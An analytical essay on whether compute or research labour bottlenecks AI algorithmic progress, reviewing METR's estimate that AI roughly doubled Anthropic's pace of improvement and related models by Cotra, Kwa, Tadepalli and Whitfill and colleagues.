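A shortage of compute or research labour slows progress only when that input is the scarcer of the two. Suppose a team can design ten large tests a year and has enough chips to run thirty. If it loses half its chips, it can still run all ten. If AI then lets the team design a hundred tests a year, it can run only fifteen, and designing two hundred would not let it run any more. Steady progress while researchers were scarce therefore doesn't rule out a hard compute limit once research labour is plentiful.

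This answer implies that laboratories used to have spare capacity for large experiments. Google's researchers, who compete for chips and sometimes lose them, would probably disagree. Steady progress is also less reliable evidence than it seems, because some measured efficiency gains came from using an old invention, the Transformer, at larger scale. The historical record counts against the strictest version of the near-frontier argument, in which every missing experiment slows progress, but it can't show how ten times as much research labour would affect progress.

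A laboratory can also choose not to scale up its experiments. If it keeps testing ideas on models of the same ability, and better algorithms cut the compute those models need to a third each year, the number of tests it can run on the same chips triples each year. AI systems that do research similarly need less compute to run. Experiments and research labour then grow together without new chips, and the limit in the CES formula, which assumes fixed compute, no longer applies. But if each test has to use a set share of the flagship model's compute, better algorithms don't make room for more tests, because the flagship still takes as many FLOP as before.

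The central question in the dispute is whether researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed ability. They probably can for most published innovations, since the gains changed little with model size, but the few most important innovations may be exceptions.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the effect of extra research labour comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use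 of its models.

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The figure depends a good deal on METR's analytical choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

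In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fitted the points quite well. If that is right, part of the year's gain came from a step that Anthropic may not be able to repeat. METR estimates a doubling overall, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

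METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but calls that share very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow Anthropic over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

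Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

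METR's result is slightly more credible because its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### How much labour a doubling takes

If AI assistance did double the pace, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

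A model's overall ability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed:

required speed-up in algorithms = 2 + (old growth from compute ÷ old growth from algorithms)

If algorithms and compute used to contribute equally to progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, since some of the speed-up may have other causes. She assumes that labour and compute matter about equally for improving algorithms, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.

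Fast progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold, close to the figure of about twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

Self-reports are a poor check, however. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. The tools and their users have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

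Kwa instead started from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Allowing for more verbose code lowers this estimate to around two. In Greenblatt's formula, 2.8 times the labour makes software progress 1.8 times as fast.

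Kwa's estimate covers only coding, and is for an earlier period, so the October figure could well be higher. But if that figure is closer to three than to ten, AI labour alone can't have caused most of a doubling in overall progress.

The same arithmetic can test the elasticity, σ. If labour alone made algorithms improve three times as fast while research compute kept growing at its old rate, then with a = 0.55, σ must be above 0.58. METR's result would then rule out the fixed proportions that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. If research compute also grew faster, the result would not rule out any value of σ.

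### The chips behind the speed-up

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic probably added research compute faster. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but experiments use chips too. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the chips used to test them become more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to buy more.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula to divide the credit. Say that AI multiplies labour by K. A laboratory that can buy compute at a constant price would then multiply its research compute by K as well, and progress would speed up by:

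K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Measured in logarithms, 55 per cent of the gain comes from labour and 45 per cent from compute. METR credits AI with 80 per cent of the total acceleration. Dividing that share in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent of the total to AI labour and 36 per cent to research compute. The remaining 20 per cent is due to other causes.

The weak point is the constant price. Anthropic has been short of chips, so it may not have been able to expand its experiments as much as it wanted. If research compute grew only by K^x, labour's part of their joint effect is:

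0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.45x)

For labour to supply 80 per cent of it, x would have to be about 0.31. If labour rose tenfold, research compute would then have only doubled relative to its earlier trend.

Anthropic's accounts show that it added a lot of compute, but not what the compute was used for. Its bill for training, research and internal use of Claude rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Testing Tadepalli's argument would require knowing how fast research compute had grown before that. It would also require separating out the internal use of Claude, because in this model, chips that run AI researchers count as labour and chips that run experiments count as compute.

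METR and Tadepalli may also be using different senses of "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, then without AI it would have had neither the ideas nor the chips, and METR's 80 per cent could be right. Tadepalli's division instead estimates how much of the speed-up would disappear if someone held research compute to its old growth rate. That makes it more useful to a government considering limits on research compute, a policy Tadepalli's argument favours.

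In an essay on measuring capabilities, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because training runs have contributed less to recent progress than outsiders assumed, while researchers still need chips for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

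### If compute grows more slowly

If algorithmic progress depends on experiments, a slowdown in compute would both limit the size of a laboratory's training runs and delay its discoveries. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how large the delay could be in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

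In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve according to:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments, λ says how much more compute helps, and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so:

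growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

In a test of two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the algorithms stayed the same within each family while the training compute varied. Models trained with ten times the compute could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale across four orders of magnitude, though it flattened a little at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it can't test the claim that experiments alone drive algorithmic progress.

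The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Longer tasks are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the slight flattening in the data is real, the delays grow, and one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

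The main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model leaves out labour, so, as they acknowledge, it can't describe a world where AI researchers speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips. They also tried a version with human labour, using an earlier estimate that gives it two thirds of the weight in research. In that version, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. Their result therefore barely changes as long as staff numbers grow at their usual pace, but it would change a lot if AI multiplied labour tenfold in a year.

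METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. That is hard to reconcile with the main version of the model, in which progress depends only on compute, unless growth in research compute sped up sharply. The forecast slowdown in compute spending also hasn't started yet. The exact dates matter less than the mechanism, which would apply whenever compute growth does slow.

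### Ten times the researchers or ten times the chips

The positions in this dispute lead to quite different predictions for a laboratory that suddenly gets ten times as much of one input. The first three rows of the table use a labour weight of 0.55.

| Position | Ten times the labour | Ten times the research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Easy substitutes (σ = 2.58) | 5.1 times the speed | 4.2 times |
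| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| Fixed proportions, with experiments scarce | No change | Up to 10 times |

The middle column assumes that every researcher gets ten times as much done, as they might with AI assistance. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less because, as Cotra notes, a team of ten doesn't produce ten times as much per hour as one person.

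The table covers only software progress, for which labour looks like the better input in the first three rows, but extra chips can also train larger models. The values that Whitfill and colleagues use in their version with labour give it twice the weight of compute in research. With these values, if a laboratory permanently had ten times the staff it would otherwise have had, its time horizon would eventually become 1.9 times as long, putting it about seven months ahead on the old trend. Ten times the compute for both experiments and training would make the time horizon 3.9 times as long, a lead of about 14 months.

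How the laboratory uses the new chips matters most in the last row. If it trains a flagship ten times as large, and its experiments have to grow in step, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. If it keeps the flagship at its present size, it can run ten times as many, or repeat the flagship run several times to measure how much of the result was due to chance. Anyone who takes the fixed-proportions view seriously should therefore want laboratories to grow their largest runs more slowly than their total compute. On the substitutes view this would help less, and the laboratory could put more of the new chips into running AI researchers that design smaller tests.
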